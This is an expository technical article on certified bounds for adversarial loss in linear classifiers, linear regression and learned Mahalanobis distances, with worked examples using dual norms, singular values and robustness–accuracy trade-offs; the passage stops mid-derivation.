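# Certified bounds on adversarial loss for linear and metric-learning models

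## Worst-case loss, attacks and certified bounds

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a class. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make many trained classifiers return the wrong class, even when a person would not notice the change. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and a model's ability to withstand them adversarial robustness. They can measure robustness by trying many changes and recording the damage, or they can prove from the model's learned weights that no change up to a stated size does more than a stated amount of damage. For deep neural networks, such proofs take a lot of computation and often give weak guarantees. For linear models, and for distances defined by a linear map, the proofs need only norms, singular values and eigenvalues, which a computer finds quickly.

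Write x for the input, y for its correct label and L(x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the size of δ may not exceed a budget ε. The adversarial loss is the largest loss the attacker can cause:

adversarial loss at (x, y) = max of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put this maximum inside the training problem by choosing the model's parameters to minimize the average adversarial loss. Any guarantee about the maximum covers only the perturbations in the chosen set. Wong and Kolter (2017) acknowledge this limit of their own method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, citing specially made glasses that fooled face recognition and plain rotations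 that fooled image classifiers, neither of which is a small change at every pixel.

### The size of a perturbation

For an input with two coordinates, the ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, so the inputs within the attacker's reach fill a disc of radius ε around x. The ℓ∞ norm is the larger of |δ₁| and |δ₂|, so the reachable inputs fill a square with sides of length 2ε, whose corners lie √2·ε from x. In d dimensions the corners lie √d·ε away. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a change of Euclidean length up to 2.8. Two published robustness figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing which norm each uses.

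A perturbation δ changes a linear model's output by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂. The dual norm of w is the largest value of this sum over perturbations of size one. For w = (3, 4), the maximum on the ℓ2 unit disc is 5, reached when δ points along w. This is the Euclidean length of w, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. On the ℓ∞ unit square, the maximum is 7, reached at the corner (1, 1). This is the sum of the absolute weights, or the ℓ1 norm, which is the dual of ℓ∞.

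### Attacks from below, certificates from above

For a deep network, nobody can compute the maximum exactly at useful scale, so an attack searches for a δ that makes the loss large. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves the point back inside the permitted set if it has left. Any δ the search returns is a permitted perturbation, so the loss it causes is a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

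A certificate approaches the same number from the other side. Typically one replaces the set of outputs the attacker can really produce with a larger set of simpler shape, and maximises the loss over that. The result is a certified bound, a number the adversarial loss provably cannot exceed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation as a chain:

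loss found by an attack ≤ adversarial loss ≤ certified bound

The worst-case loss lies between the loss an attack achieves and the certified upper bound. Better attacks and better proofs narrow this range. The certified bound is tight if some permitted perturbation attains it. For a linear model with one output, the loss from the best attack equals the best certified bound.

It is unclear how far attacks usually fall below the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search does about as well as it can, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that such a search never reaches. Caution is also warranted because two defences that had looked strong, defensive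 distillation and training against the fast gradient sign method, failed once other researchers built stronger attacks.

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training input and minimises the loss at the point the attack finds, which is a lower bound on the adversarial loss. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains why this can mislead. The loss is underestimated wherever the attack happens to do badly, so the optimiser moves towards those parameters. Minimising an upper bound instead steers the optimiser away from parameters for which the bound is loose, since it overestimates their loss. This is safer, but it also discards models that are robust in ways the bound cannot capture.

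Melis and colleagues give figures that show both effects. They trained a network against attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, and 41.99% under AutoAttack, a standard attack suite. Its certified accuracy was about zero, because the verification software proved robustness for none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. A second network of the same architecture, trained with a certified bound in its objective, scored 53.69% on unaltered images, 36.69% under attack and 35.84% certified. The second network's true robust accuracy therefore lies within a band less than one percentage point wide, while the first network's could be almost anything up to 41.99%. The first network may well be more robust, but nobody can show that it is.

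The best current methods for deep networks combine the two kinds of bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes losses that can be adjusted continuously between the attack's lower bound and the certified upper bound. Such a mixture is not an upper bound, so the guarantee requires separate verification after training. De Palma notes that even with these losses, certified models still lose more accuracy in exchange for robustness than attack-trained models do.

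### From a bound on the loss to a radius

A certified bound on a classifier's worst-case loss proves that no permitted perturbation causes an error if the bound is below a threshold that depends on the loss function. For the cross-entropy loss, the threshold is log 2, about 0.693, because a model that scores some wrong class at least as high as the correct one gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, the threshold is 1.

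The certified bound grows with the perturbation budget ε. The largest ε at which the bound stays under the threshold is a certified radius, and perturbations smaller than this provably cannot change the decision at x. Wong and Kolter found this radius in five or six steps of Newton's method per image. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, the correctly classified images had certified ℓ∞ radii of around 0.007. Training on the certified bound at ε = 0.1 raised them to about 0.1. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input with a different decision, and a successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance. These directions are the reverse of those for losses.

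Attacks and certified radii for individual inputs give two error rates over a test set. The empirical robust error, or attack error, is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies, either unperturbed or after an attack within the budget ε. The certified robust error is the share that the model misclassifies unperturbed or for which no radius above ε is certified. The true robust error lies between them. Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network had an attack error of 4.11% and a certified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1, so for about 170 of the 10,000 test images the attack failed but robustness was not certified. The same architecture with ordinary training had an attack error of 81.68% and a certified error of 100%.

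The gap between attack error and certified error can be much wider. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, tested a classifier that takes a vote among the 11 nearest training images. On MNIST, with Euclidean distance and an ℓ2 budget of 1, its attack error was 10.4% and its certified error was 36.0%. With a single nearest neighbour, they could compute the smallest harmful perturbation exactly, so both errors were 27.4%.

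The calculations above use the correct label y, which is available for a labelled test set but not for a new input in deployment. For a new input, one can run the same calculation with the predicted class in place of y. The result proves that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that is confidently wrong at x stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. For example, a program that answers "7" to every image has an infinite certified radius everywhere but misreads about nine digits in ten. The certified robust error therefore counts a wrong answer as a failure whatever its radius.

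### Stretching: singular values and eigenvalues

A linear model with several outputs multiplies the input by a matrix W. In two dimensions, a matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, which may be flattened to a line segment, and the singular values of W are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1) triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its ellipse has half-lengths 3 and 1. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm and written σmax(W), is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector's Euclidean length. Under diag(3, 1), a perturbation of length 0.1 is mapped to one of length between 0.1 and 0.3.

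An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix rescales without turning, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if M has no negative eigenvalues. In two dimensions, plotting vᵀMv as a height above the plane of v gives a bowl, or a trough with a level floor if one eigenvalue is zero. For M = diag(9, 1), the height above the unit circle ranges from 1 to 9, and the maximum is the largest eigenvalue, λmax(M).

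Any matrix of the form M = LᵀL is positive semidefinite, because vᵀMv is the squared length of Lv. Its largest eigenvalue is the square of L's largest singular value. For example, if L = diag(3, 1), then M = diag(9, 1), so the largest singular value of L is 3 and the largest eigenvalue of M is 9.

### Learned distances

Many methods classify an input by its distance to stored examples. The simplest, k-nearest-neighbour classification, finds the k closest training points and returns the majority class among them. Euclidean distance treats every coordinate alike, which is seldom right for the task. Metric learning fits the distance to data instead, most often in this form:

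d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) = ‖Lx − Lx′‖², with M = LᵀL

Equivalently, one applies the linear map L to both points and takes the ordinary squared distance. The documentation paper for the software library *metric-learn* (2019) gives the same equivalence for the unsquared distance. With M = diag(9, 1), a point one unit to the right of x is at squared distance 9, and a point one unit above it is at squared distance 1. "Mahalanobis distance" originally meant the case where M is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013) acknowledge in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* that the field uses the term for any positive semidefinite M. They also take the square root, which does not change the ranking of neighbours.

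Training data for M come as pairs or as triplets. A pair loss penalises two similar points for lying further apart than some threshold, and two dissimilar points for lying closer than another. A triplet consists of an input x, a point p of the same class and a point n of a different class. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), a widely used method, includes the triplet loss

max(0, 1 + d_M(x, p) − d_M(x, n))

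which falls to zero once the distance margin, d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p), reaches 1.

A large distance margin does not guarantee robustness, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*. The margin is measured after L is applied, but the attacker perturbs x beforehand, and a learned L can magnify a tiny perturbation enough to change the nearest neighbour. Multiplying L by 10 increases every distance margin a hundredfold, but it does not change the ranking of neighbours, so every decision and the distance from x to the nearest change of decision stay the same.

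### From robust optimisation to certificates

Planning for the worst case is older than machine learning. Mądry and colleagues trace their min–max problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, and robust optimisation later became a separate field that studies problems whose data may vary within a known set. It was first connected to machine learning through regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to a training loss. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) lists a 1997 result by El Ghaoui and Lebret among the earliest equivalences between robust optimisation and regularisation. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) collects similar results for two standard forms of penalised regression.

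The central result for classification concerns the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the regularised version is exactly equivalent to a robust optimisation problem with no regularisation penalty. The adversary in that problem has a single budget for the whole training set, whereas the adversarial loss gives the attacker a separate budget for each input. The equivalence therefore helps to explain why wide-margin classifiers generalise, but it doesn't provide a certified radius for a particular test point.

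Adversarial examples made the per-input version of the problem urgent. Biggio and colleagues in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues independently, showed that small perturbations can make trained classifiers fail. For several years afterwards, researchers proposed defences and new attacks broke them. The certified defences presented in 2018 were an attempt to escape that cycle. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST together with a proof that no ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%. Wong and Kolter, working at the same time on deeper networks, proved a bound of 5.82% for the same attack size.

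In 2020, Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first verification method for nearest-neighbour classifiers with a Mahalanobis distance. Verification matters for learned distances because they can be much less robust than Euclidean distance at similar accuracy. On MNIST with one nearest neighbour, the error on unaltered images was 3.2% for LMNN, a learned metric, and 3.3% for Euclidean distance. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the exact robust error was 64.1% for LMNN and 11.2% for Euclidean distance.

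## Linear models with one output: the exact worst-case loss

A linear model with one output computes a score w·x + b, which is the prediction in regression. In classification with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of the score is the decision, and the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the decision is correct. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is. The attacker therefore only has to make w·δ as large, or as negative, as the budget allows.

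Hölder's inequality bounds w·δ for any ℓp budget:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For ℓ∞, the inequality holds because the sum w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … is at most |w₁||δ₁| + |w₂||δ₂| + …, which is at most ‖δ‖∞ times the ℓ1 norm of w, since no |δᵢ| exceeds ‖δ‖∞. For ℓ2, it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In each case, the norm on w is the dual of the norm on δ, written ‖w‖* from here on, so a perturbation within the budget shifts the score by at most ε‖w‖*.

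Some permitted perturbation always reaches this limit. Under ℓ2 it is δ = εw/‖w‖₂, a step of length ε along the weights. Under ℓ∞ it is δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), a step of ε in every coordinate. Under ℓ1 it is a step of ε in the single coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) derive their formula for the regression loss from the inequality and the fact that it is attained. The fast gradient sign method takes the ℓ∞ step, so it is an optimal ℓ∞ attack on a linear model.

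### Squared, hinge and logistic loss

Reversing the best perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖*, and scaling it down gives every shift in between. The reachable scores therefore fill an interval of half-width ε‖w‖* around the original score, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the result in this generality, for any convex loss with a mild continuity condition. With r for the residual, the difference between y and the prediction, the three standard cases are:

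squared loss: (|r| + ε‖w‖*)²

hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*)

logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖*))

In regression, the attacker pushes the prediction further from y, on the side where it already lies. In classification, the attacker reduces the margin. Both losses fall as the margin grows, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at margin m − ε‖w‖*.

The weight vector w = (3, 4) has dual norm 5 for ℓ2 attacks and 7 for ℓ∞ attacks. A prediction with residual 1 has squared loss 1. With ε = 0.1, the worst ℓ2 perturbation has coordinates of magnitude 0.06 and 0.08 and shifts the score by 0.5, so the adversarial loss is 1.5² = 2.25. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation has both coordinates of magnitude 0.1 and shifts the score by 0.7, so the adversarial loss is 1.7² = 2.89. For a classifier with the same weights and a margin of 2, the logistic loss rises from 0.127 to 0.201 under ℓ2 and to 0.241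 under ℓ∞.

The decision changes only if the attacker reduces the margin to zero, which takes a perturbation of size m/‖w‖*. This certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. With a margin of 2, it is 2/5 = 0.4 under ℓ2 and 2/7 ≈ 0.286 under ℓ∞. For a point with label +1, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.24, −0.32), which exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.286 because the second coordinate moves by 0.32. Setting the worst-case logistic loss equal to log 2, or the worst-case hinge loss equal to 1, gives the same radii.

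A linear model with weights spread over many coordinates is much more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ2 norm of its weights suggests. If d weights all have size 1/√d, the ℓ2 norm of w is 1 but the ℓ1 norm is √d, so with 10,000 inputs an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 can shift the score by 1. Linear models can therefore have adversarial examples without the nonlinearity of deep networks, which early work had considered the cause.

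### Training on the exact loss

For fixed δ, the loss at x + δ is convex in the weights w, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The average adversarial loss over a training set is therefore also convex in w, so any local minimum is global. The optimiser also minimises the adversarial loss itself rather than a lower or upper bound.

The formulas look like ordinary losses with a norm penalty, and it is worth being exact about when they are. For the absolute error |r| the worst case is |r| + ε‖w‖*, so adversarial training is the same thing as adding a norm penalty of weight ε. For the squared loss, expanding the square and averaging over the data gives

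mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖* · (mean of |r|) + ε²‖w‖*²

Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the mean squared error, and Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁, which sets many weights exactly to zero. Both fix λ in advance. In the worst-case loss, the coefficient on the norm contains the mean absolute residual, so it is larger when the model fits worse.

The difference disappears if the mean absolute residual is constant. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions for this in their 2023 paper: the outputs are non-negative, the inputs have mean zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. Every residual is then non-negative, so the mean absolute residual equals the mean output. The penalty then depends on w only through its norm, and for some λ the ℓ∞-trained model is exactly a Lasso solution and the ℓ2-trained model a ridge solution. No closed formula gives λ from ε. The match holds approximately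 when the inputs are symmetrically distributed around zero. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, ℓ∞ adversarial training and Lasso produce almost indistinguishable weights over the whole range of penalties.

The two methods differ at both ends of that range. Ridge shrinks the weights gradually and never makes them all zero, whereas adversarial training returns w = 0 once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. Here X holds the training inputs as rows, y holds the outputs, and the norm in the numerator is the one used to measure the attacker's perturbation. On the diabetes data, the weights trained against ℓ2 attacks all become zero at an ε of about 0.3.

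With more weights than data points, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest norm. Adversarial training returns it for every ε up to a positive threshold, whereas ridge reaches it only in the limit as λ goes to zero (as does Lasso, with some care, since its solution may not be unique). To see why, consider a single data point with y = 1 and x of length 1, so that the best w is αx for some α ≥ 0. The adversarial loss is (|1 − α| + εα)². The expression inside the square changes at the constant rate ε − 1 as α rises from 0 to 1, and it increases beyond 1. The minimum is therefore at α = 1, a perfect fit, whenever ε is below 1, and it jumps to α = 0 when ε exceeds 1. Ridge gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly from 1 toward 0 as λ grows.

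The threshold is some evidence that the minimum-norm interpolator is robust, because it gives a known radius at which adversarial training produces the same model. In simulations with 60 data points, the threshold grew as the researchers added features. However, this argument requires the norm that the interpolator minimizes to match the norm that limits the attack. For the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator under ℓ∞ attack, the bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features, and other examples in the literature do become less robust as features are added.

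### Norm penalties in classification

For the hinge loss, an additive penalty gives an upper bound:

max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*) ≤ max(0, 1 − m) + ε‖w‖*

The two sides are equal when m is at most 1. For a point well beyond the margin, the left side is zero because the attacker cannot raise the loss, but the right side still includes the full penalty. The same inequality holds for the logistic loss, whose slope is never steeper than 1.

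A penalised loss is thus a valid certified bound, but often a loose one. With w = (3, 4), margin 2 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the exact worst-case hinge loss is 0 and the penalised one is 0.5. The penalised hinge loss reaches its threshold of 1 at ε = 0.2, so it certifies only half the true radius of 0.4. The penalised logistic loss certifies a radius of only 0.113. For a linear classifier trained with a norm penalty, it is therefore better to compute radii from m/‖w‖* than from the training objective.

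In Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's result for the support vector machine, the additive penalty is exact because the adversary can use its entire shared budget on a point that already incurs a loss.

### One family for square-root Lasso and adversarial regression

Square-root Lasso minimises √(mean of r²) + ε‖w‖₁. Statisticians proposed it because a good λ for the ordinary Lasso depends on how noisy the outputs are, which is seldom known, and taking the square root removes this dependence. It is also a robust regression in which the adversary alters the table of training inputs, with a limit on the total change to each column (feature), whereas adversarial training limits the change to each row (example).

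Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place both methods in a single family. Their adversary moves the training distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance, which measures the cost of transporting probability from one place to another. The adversary may move inputs but not outputs. The distance has an order k, and a higher order makes it costlier to move a few points a long way. For every k from 2 to ∞ they prove that the worst-case mean squared error equals

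max of (1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)² over all tᵢ ≥ 0 with ‖t‖_k ≤ n^(1/k) · ε

This is adversarial regression in which the attacker chooses a budget tᵢ for each of the n data points, under a joint limit that depends on k. At k = ∞, every tᵢ is ε, which gives ordinary adversarial training. At k = 2, the best budgets for the attacker are proportional to the absolute values of the residuals rᵢ, and the worst-case loss is (√(mean of r²) + ε‖w‖*)². If the attack norm is ℓ∞, this is the square of the square-root Lasso objective. Below k = 2, the worst-case loss is infinite.

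Suppose two data points have residuals 1 and 3, with w = (3, 4) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. With equal budgets, the mean loss is (1.5² + 3.5²)/2 = 7.25. At k = 2, the attacker spends 0.045 on the first point and 0.134 on the second, which has the larger residual, and the mean loss rises to 7.49. The attacker can always choose equal budgets, so the k = 2 value is a certified upper bound on the average adversarial squared loss at the same ε. The bound is tight when all residuals have the same size.

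The error rates are for the in-sample error, the average squared gap between fitted and noiseless outputs at the training inputs. Stefansson and colleagues assume a linear truth with Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, and set ε proportional to √(log d / n) for d features. The error then falls at least as fast as 1/√n, with high probability. It falls as 1/n if the attack norm is ℓ∞, the true weights are sparse, and the inputs satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that no small group of features nearly duplicates others. The rates are the same for every k, and ε does not depend on the noise level. Simulations at k = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ followed both rates. Square-root Lasso also interpolates at a positive radius, generally a larger one than adversarial training does.

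An ε chosen this way shrinks as data accumulate. It is a regularisation setting, and a defender who faces perturbations of a fixed size has to use a different ε. In the 2023 experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, the training radius with the lowest adversarial test error did not always equal the radius of the test attack, so matching the two may not be best.

### Solvers, kernels and training dynamics

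General-purpose convex solvers handle these problems accurately but slowly. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, turn the regression problem into a sequence of ridge regressions, using the identity

(a + b)² = min of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over 0 < η < 1

with a = |r| and b = ε‖w‖*. For the example above, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the minimum is at η = 2/3, and the two terms are 1.5 and 0.75, which again add up to 2.25. The algorithm alternates between updating η for each data point and solving a weighted ridge problem. For logistic loss they replace the norm by an extra variable that must be at least as large, which leaves a smooth objective. After k steps the error of their accelerated method is of order 1/k², compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on fast-gradient-sign examples. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, their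 regression solver finished in under five minutes, and the general solver CVXPY had not converged after a day. With a default radius, ℓ∞ adversarial training explained 35% of the variance in the trait, and cross-validated Lasso 38%, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges.

Kernel methods apply a linear model f to a feature vector φ(x), which may have infinitely many coordinates. The worst-case loss over input perturbations then has no closed form. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker perturb φ(x) directly. The worst-case squared loss is again (|r| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm in the kernel's function space. This is an upper bound on the loss from any input perturbation that moves φ(x) by at most ε. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), an input change of Euclidean length ρ moves the features by √(2 − 2exp(−γρ²)),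 so with γ = 1, an input change of length 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.141. The bound is generally loose because many feature perturbations don't correspond to any input.

Plain gradient descent can converge very slowly even though the loss is convex. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study ℓ∞ logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate even after the attack. With any constant step size, the direction of w converges to the one that maximizes the smallest worst-case margin, m − ε‖w‖₁, among weights of Euclidean length 1. This classifier generally differs from the one that ordinary training finds. The error in direction after t steps is of order log log t / log t, and for any number of steps there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum.

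*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies stochastic gradient descent on a stream of Gaussian data, with squared loss and ℓ2 attacks. Up to constants that do not depend on the dimension, the risk evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a step size and a ridge penalty that both adapt during training. If the process converges, the limit is a ridge solution. No constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, even without noise in the outputs.

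### The trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk

Robust models often predict unaltered inputs less well, and in linear regression one can compute how much less. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the outputs are w₀·x plus Gaussian noise. Write R(w) for the ordinary risk, the expected squared residual on new data. The residual is itself Gaussian, so its mean absolute value is √(2/π) times √R(w), and taking expectations in the closed form gives

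adversarial risk = R(w) + 2√(2/π) · ε‖w‖* · √R(w) + ε²‖w‖*²

*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) uses this formula for any attack norm and any input covariance. The true weights w₀ minimise R(w), and w = 0 minimises the norm, so the most robust model lies somewhere between the two.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) solves the case of ℓ2 attacks and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Every model on the optimal trade-off curve is w₀ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. With w₀ = (3, 4), input and noise variances of 1 and ε = 0.1, the most robust model is about 0.98w₀. Shrinking has little effect here, lowering the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 2.04 and raising the ordinary risk from 1 to 1.01. At ε = 0.5 the best factor is 0.87, the adversarial risk falls from 11.24 to 10.29, and the ordinary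 risk rises to 1.40. More data or computation can't remove this trade-off, because these risks are calculated with w₀ already known.

With finite data, adversarial training can lower the ordinary risk as well as the adversarial risk. Javanmard and colleagues let the numbers of data points and weights grow together at a fixed ratio. When there are fewer data points than weights, training at small to moderate radii lowers both risks, presumably because it curbs overfitting as any norm penalty would. With ten data points per weight, the benefit is almost gone, and ordinary risk soon rises with the training radius. As the ratio of data points to weights increases further, adversarial training approaches the optimal trade-off curve.

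For general norms and covariances, Dohmatob and Scetbon show that minimising the excess ordinary risk plus ε²‖w‖*² gives an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In the example with ε = 0.5, this rule gives 0.8w₀, whose adversarial risk of 10.51 is about 2% above the optimum. They call the excess ordinary risk of the rule's model a free-lunch threshold. A user who tolerates at least this much excess risk can have near-optimal robustness, while a stricter accuracy requirement may reduce robustness. Because the constants are unspecified, these results show where accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not exactly how much robustness is lost.

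In classification, multiplying w by 0.87 changes no decision and no certified radius, so the shrinkage that creates the trade-off in the simplest regression case has no effect. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if improving one requires changing the direction of w in a way that harms the other. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analyse such conflicts with Gaussian inputs whose features come in blocks, each with its own variance, importance to the label and exposure to attack. They split the adversarial error into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that are classified correctly but close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the result. Some directions can be defended without losing accuracy, but defending others reduces it. With a single block and plenty of data, every form of adversarial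 training performs the same.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) study which norm penalty to add to adversarial training when data are scarce, in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. Penalizing the dual of the attack norm, such as ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations, can improve both robustness and accuracy considerably over other penalties, and the choice matters more as ε grows. Their exact formulas assume uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, labels from a noisy linear rule, and dimension and sample size that go to infinity together.

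Two papers from late 2026 report a conflict between ordinary and adversarial risk beyond linear models. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, over a range of attack radii, no classifier can attain the best possible worst-case convergence rates for both risks at once, though both still go to zero as data accumulate. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, except in a special case, the model that minimises adversarial risk keeps a constant excess ordinary error even with infinite data.

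## Linear models with several outputs: bounds from singular values

In a linear model Wx with several outputs, each row of W produces one output. A classifier has one row per class and predicts the class with the highest score, while a regression model has one row per predicted quantity. A perturbation δ shifts the outputs by Wδ, and the δ that moves one output furthest rarely moves another furthest. This section limits the ℓ2 norm of δ because singular values measure how much W stretches Euclidean length. Limiting each coordinate of δ separately leads to a harder problem.

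### The exact radius of a linear classifier

Let w_j be the row for class j, f_j = w_j·x its score, and y the predicted class. Class j overtakes y when the gap f_y − f_j falls to zero. A perturbation changes this gap by (w_y − w_j)·δ, so against a single rival the problem is the one-output problem with weight vector w_y − w_j. The distance from x to the boundary with class j is therefore (f_y − f_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖. The decision changes as soon as any rival overtakes y, which gives

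exact radius = min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖

Suppose the weight matrix has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and x = (1, 0.5). The scores are 2, 0.5 and −1.5, so the model predicts class 1. Class 2 scores 1.5 less than class 1, and the boundary between them is 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.671 from x. Class 3 scores 3.5 less, and its boundary with class 1 is 3.5/√10 ≈ 1.107 away. The exact radius is the smaller distance, 0.671. The perturbation (−0.6, 0.3) has this length and moves x to (0.4, 0.8), where classes 1 and 2 both score 0.8. Here the class with the second-highest score has the nearest boundary, but a class with a lower score can have a nearer one if its weights differ more from those of the predicted class.

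The multiclass hinge loss also has an exact worst case, where y is now the correct class. It is the largest value of 1 − (f_y − f_j) + ε‖w_y − w_j‖ over the rivals j, or zero if all of these are negative. The maximum over δ can be taken separately for each rival because the loss depends only on the worst one. Cross-entropy adds up contributions from all the rivals, and no single δ is worst for all of them, so replacing each gap by its own worst case gives a certified but slightly loose bound. In the example with ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.604 and the true maximum is about 0.578.

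### A cheaper radius from the spectral norm

The difference of two rows can be written as w_y − w_j = Wᵀ(e_y − e_j), where e_j is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The vector e_y − e_j has length √2, and Wᵀ stretches no vector by more than σmax(W). Hence ‖w_y − w_j‖ ≤ √2·σmax(W) for every pair of classes, and

spectral radius = (f_y − highest rival score)/(√2·σmax(W))

is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive the same formula from the outputs. They use the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, which for the map Wx is σmax(W). A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most σmax·ε. The most harmful move of that length lowers the predicted class's score by σmax·ε/√2 and raises the rival's by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by √2·σmax·ε.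 Brau and colleagues state the result for any ℓp norm, with 2^(1/q) in place of √2, where q is the exponent of the dual norm.

In the example, σmax(W) = 2.303 and the spectral radius is 1.5/3.257 = 0.461, about 31% below the exact radius. The difference comes from the inequality ‖Wᵀ(e_y − e_j)‖ ≤ √2·σmax(W), which is an equality only when e_y − e_j points along a left singular vector of W for σmax. The inequality is nearly tight for class 3, with 3.16 on the left and 3.26 on the right, but for class 2, the nearest rival, the left side is only 2.24. The spectral radius thus divides the small gap of class 2 by a bound that is close to the norm for class 3.

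Subtracting the average row from every row of W can recover part of this loss. This shifts all scores by the same amount, so it changes no decision, gap or exact radius. It can reduce σmax(W) and never increases it. In the example, σmax falls from 2.303 to √5 ≈ 2.236 and the spectral radius rises to 0.474. With two classes, the centred matrix always gives the exact radius.

For a purely linear classifier, though, there is little reason to use the spectral-norm radius instead of the exact one. The norms ‖w_y − w_j‖ depend only on W, so one can compute them once (45 norms for ten classes) and reuse them for every input. The spectral form is more useful when W is one step of a longer computation, or when a training objective needs a single number that covers all pairs. Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove an intermediate version for networks, which uses the exact row differences in the last layer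 and a Lipschitz constant only for the layers before it. With no earlier layers, that constant is 1 and their condition reduces to the exact radius.

### The spectral bound on squared loss

For regression, write r = Wx − y for the vector of errors, where y is now a vector of targets. The perturbed loss is ‖r + Wδ‖². By the triangle inequality, ‖r + Wδ‖ is at most ‖r‖ + ‖Wδ‖, and ‖Wδ‖ is at most εσmax(W). The adversarial loss is therefore at most

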